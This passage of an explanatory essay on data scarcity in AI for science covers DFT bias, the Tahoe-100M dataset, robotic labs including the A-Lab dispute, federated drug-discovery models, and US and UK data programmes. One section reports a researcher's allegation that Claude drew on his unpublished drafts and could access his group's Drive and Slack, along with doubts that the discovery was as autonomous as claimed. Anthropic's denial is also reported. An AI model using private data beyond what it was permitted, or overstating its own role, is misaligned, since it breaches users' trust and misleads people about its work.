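The network also learns the errors of DFT. The version of DFT used for OMol25 makes molecules attract each other slightly too strongly, and *DFT Accuracy on Crystal Structure Prediction with Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) reports that a model trained on the dataset "inherits this bias". More calculations of the same kind don't correct it. Averaging 100 measurements makes the random error ten times smaller, but it doesn't reduce an error that is always in the same direction.

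*UniFFBench* (2025) used laboratory measurements to test crystal models trained on simulations. The four most stable models had average density errors of up to about 10 per cent, while practical work requires errors of no more than 2 to 3 per cent. Errors were typically two to three times larger for minerals in which different elements share the same positions, a kind of disorder mostly missing from simulated datasets. Models with more training data completed every simulation, but their density errors were still 5.3 and 6.9 per cent.

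A small number of better calculations can correct less accurate ones. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) cites a finding that models trained on 90% quick, less accurate calculations and 10% better ones can match models trained on eight times as many of the better calculations and nothing else. Models can also combine calculations with experimental results.

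A more ambitious idea is to learn how the answer changes from one approximation to another. Suppose three increasingly accurate methods give an energy of 10.8, 10.4 and 10.2. The second drop is half the first, and if the drops keep halving, the energy approaches 10.0, which none of the methods produced. *Can Machine Learning Potentials Be More Accurate Than the Methods* (2026) describes learning across a continuous range of DFT methods, and says preliminary work with another family of methods showed that a model can be more accurate than the methods it learned from. The approach works only if the errors follow a pattern, and only a measurement or a calculation that needs much more computing power can confirm that they do.

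### A hundred million cells

Nobody can yet calculate from first principles how a whole cell will respond to a drug, so biologists have to measure it. In 2025 Tahoe Therapeutics released Tahoe-100M, a dataset built for training predictive models. It records gene activity in about 100 million cells from 50 cancer cell lines after some 1,100 drug treatments. These treatments cover fewer than 400 different drugs, most of them at three doses.

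The company kept the cost down by growing many cell lines together, treating them at once, and using small genetic differences to identify which line each cell came from. Fifty lines and 1,100 treatments make 55,000 combinations, with about 1,800 cells for each. There are again far fewer different examples than cells, but 55,000 is still many more than the 1,543 perturbations in the larger of the GEARS datasets.

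There was good reason to expect such data to help, because in the tests by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, the one approach that consistently beat simple averages had been trained on data from perturbation experiments on another type of cell. Tahoe-100M contains many experiments of this kind. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research centre in California, used Tahoe-100M and other datasets to train a model called State. In 2025 its developers reported that, on large datasets, State was more than 30 per cent better than earlier methods at distinguishing the effects of different treatments.

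The developers made that comparison themselves, and it mainly tests the model's design. To find out what the extra measurements contributed, researchers would need to train separate versions of the same model on a tenth, a third and all of the treatments, then test each version on drugs that were not in its training data. Tahoe-100M also covers only cancer cells grown in a laboratory, so a model that predicts them well could still be wrong about a healthy liver.

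### Robots that choose the next experiment

A fixed dataset may lack the measurement a model most needs. Tom Kalil, a science-policy adviser, cites a Google researcher's view in the Federation of American Scientists' *AI for science* that the ability to generate data is more valuable than any static dataset. In an automated laboratory, a model proposes an experiment, robots run it, and the result updates the model before it proposes another.

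The model can choose by giving each untested recipe a score:

score = predicted result + k × uncertainty

The number k sets how much the laboratory explores. Suppose the model predicts 80 for recipe A, give or take 2, and 75 for recipe B, give or take 10. With k at 1, A scores 82 and B scores 85, so the robots test B although A has the higher prediction. If B's measured result is 70, the model lowers its predictions for similar recipes and narrows their margins of error.

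CRESt, a system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used a loop of this kind to look for fuel-cell catalysts. Its developers reported in Nature in 2025 that it tried more than 900 chemical mixtures and ran 3,500 electrochemical tests in three months. The best catalyst, made of eight elements, delivered 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. Much of a gain per dollar can come from using less of an expensive metal, so the catalyst was not 9.3 times as powerful.

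At that rate the laboratory could run 14,000 tests a year. The table compares this with the number of results that less selective methods would need, assuming one test per result.

| Data needed | Number of results | Time at 14,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every mixture of eight elements, in steps of 10% | 19,448 | 1.4 years |
| Every mixture of eight elements, in steps of 5% | 888,030 | 63 years |
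| As many results as OMol25 has calculations | 140 million | 10,000 years |
| Every pair of the 19,264 genes in the cell experiment | 186 million | 13,000 years |

Biologists can test many genes in one dish, so the last figure is too pessimistic for them. Even so, a hundred laboratories working at this speed would need more than a century to complete either of the last two rows. Automated laboratories suit methods that learn from a few well-chosen experiments. For example, CRESt found its catalyst after testing less than a twentieth of the number of mixtures in the first row.

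The loop also depends on interpreting each result correctly. In November 2023 the team at A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reported in Nature that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, and described the compounds as novel. Robots mixed and heated powders, and software identified the products from how they scattered X-rays.

Leeman, Schoop and colleagues concluded in the journal PRX Energy in 2024 that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They judged the automated X-ray analysis unreliable and argued that about two thirds of the claimed compounds were probably known, disordered materials, in which elements share positions in the crystal. The calculations that predicted the target compounds had given each element its own position, so a known disordered material looked like a new, ordered one. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, conceded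 that a person could analyse the X-ray patterns better but defended the laboratory as a demonstration of automated synthesis.

The critics have a stronger case against A-Lab's claims of novelty than against its claims of automation, since the robots did make and test materials without much help. But misidentifying a product does more harm in an automated laboratory than in an ordinary one, because the model may use the wrong result to choose the next experiment. Simulated datasets also tend to leave out the kind of disorder that led to A-Lab's errors, so a model trained on them would have trouble detecting the mistake.

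### Shared models and private molecules

Drug companies already have many measurements, including failed ones that are rarely published, but sharing them could reveal molecular structures that can be very valuable to competitors. Federated learning lets companies train a model together without showing each other their molecules. Each company trains a copy of the same network on its own data and sends only the parameter changes to a central computer, which combines them and returns an improved network to everyone.

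The changes could reveal private information, so the companies disguise them. Suppose one company wants to raise a parameter by 0.03 and another wants to lower it by 0.01. They agree on a secret number, say 5. The first adds 5 to its change and sends 5.03, and the second subtracts 5 from its change and sends −5.01. The central computer adds the two numbers and gets the correct total, 0.02, but can't work out either company's change.

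Ten drug companies did this in MELLODDY, a European project that ran from 2019 to 2022. They trained on more than 2.6 billion measurements of over 21 million molecules. Each company shared the main body of the network but kept private the final layers, which predicted the results of its own tests.

The gains were modest. The partners reported that the shared models were about 4 per cent better at sorting active molecules from inactive ones and could make reliable predictions for about 10 per cent more molecules. The benefit was greatest for safety tests and for predicting how the body absorbs and removes a drug, probably because companies run similar tests in these areas. Competitors' data help less when each company studies different proteins. Outside scientists gained little because the molecules and measurements stayed private.

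Several drug companies, including AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson, began a similar effort in 2025 to train OpenFold3, an open counterpart of AlphaFold 3, on their unpublished protein structures. Co-folding models lack this kind of data for unfamiliar drugs.

### An enzyme system that two groups found

A scientist who discusses unpublished work with a chatbot relies on the company's promises about how it uses the conversation. A dispute in September 2026 showed how hard it can be to settle doubts about this afterwards. Anthropic said in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its model had made the discovery with only high-level direction from its scientists. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

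The search was for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 copies of Claude worked for 21 hours, gathering more than 200,000 possible examples and narrowing them to about 3,500 candidate systems, then to some 20, according to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*. One copy found a repeating pattern beside the gene for one of these enzymes in very large viruses that infect bacteria. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that each repeat is about 200 DNA letters long.

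Much of the evidence came from other people's laboratory work. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points out that a 2021 paper had already described an enzyme of this kind and the DNA beside it. To see whether the repeats did anything, Anthropic used RNA measurements that another group had published in 2022 after infecting bacteria with one of the viruses. Its own scientists then put the repeats into the bacterium E. coli, where they also produced small RNA molecules. Perfil notes that the scientists have not shown whether the enzyme works or uses those molecules.

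Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said he had been studying the same system for four years. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he had given Claude drafts of his thesis and of papers on the enzymes. Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026) reports that, by his account, Claude could also access parts of his group's Google Drive and Slack messages.

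Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists can't see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. Mestre doesn't claim to have proof, but in Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he considers it more plausible that the search involved more existing knowledge and human direction than "autonomous" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin says four of the six people who wrote Anthropic's paper are senior molecular biologists.

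Mestre's group says it found the RNA molecules by analysing data from the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic used. If so, the crucial measurements were public, his unpublished contribution was the interpretation, and the two groups could have reached the same result independently. The result would then be a good example of how much an AI system can find in existing measurements. But producing those measurements required infecting bacteria in an experiment, and further experiments will be needed to learn what the enzyme does.

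The suspicion alone may make data scarcer. Finkelstein told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News, that many scientists may now hesitate to give unpublished results to such tools. Mestre is winding down the projects he ran with Claude.

### What public programmes have delivered

Open datasets help a whole field, but the people who build them often gain little, so markets and ordinary grants tend to produce too few. In the Federation of American Scientists interview, Kalil said researchers ask what dataset they could make with $500,000 to $1 million, rather than which one would transform their subject. He said recreating the Protein Data Bank would cost $15 billion, which is 50% more than the lower estimate cited earlier and equal to 15,000 grants of $1 million.

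The US government began the Genesis Mission, its largest attempt to fill the gap, in November 2025. By July 2026 the mission had commitments of more than $5 billion, and over 15 federal agencies were to contribute datasets, funding or facilities, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The money covers much more than data.

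So far, most of the progress on data has come from making existing measurements usable. AZoM's *American Science Cloud Accelerates Discovery Across Disciplines Using Advanced AI Techniques* explains that instruments often record raw numbers without the notes a model needs to interpret them, such as which sample or setting produced them. Access is another obstacle. The Genesis Mission's American Science Cloud is meant to connect 17 national laboratories and 28 research facilities, which require dozens of login systems, according to Berkeley Lab's *How the Genesis Mission’s American Science Cloud Advances Innovation*.

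A year into the Genesis Mission, teams had brought hundreds of datasets up to a common standard. In FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*, Darío Gil, who directs the mission, said a "huge amount of effort" was still needed. The number of datasets is weak evidence of their size or value, and a model trained on them would be better evidence. The first package from the mission's data and model teams, released in October, contained guidance and workflows for AI coding tools, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Releases Genesis Agent Skills for AI-Driven Research* (2026).

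New measurements will take longer. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 12 awards totaling $159 million, which brought the portfolio to 297 projects. One award funds a project led by the University of California San Diego to make the database of RNA structures five times as large. Others pay for simulations, chip design and the control of particle accelerators.

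Britain's OpenBind, announced in June 2025 with up to £8 million of public money, targets the data gap that limits AlphaFold 3 more directly. Within five years, it plans to measure how 500,000 drug-like molecules attach to proteins. That works out at up to £16 a molecule, which isn't directly comparable with the roughly $50,000 for each structure in the Protein Data Bank, because OpenBind can soak crystals of one protein in many different molecules and use a national X-ray facility that already exists. But the resulting collection will cover far fewer proteins than molecules, and the tests on Mac1 suggest that unfamiliar proteins may be a harder problem than unfamiliar molecules.

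Funding for the American programme is unsettled. FedScoop reports that both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Department of Energy's AI and quantum office, and that a Senate committee proposed capping spending on related work at about $468 million. Companies have promised another $2.5 billion, but as computing power, access to models and similar help, which does little for laboratories that need people to run experiments.
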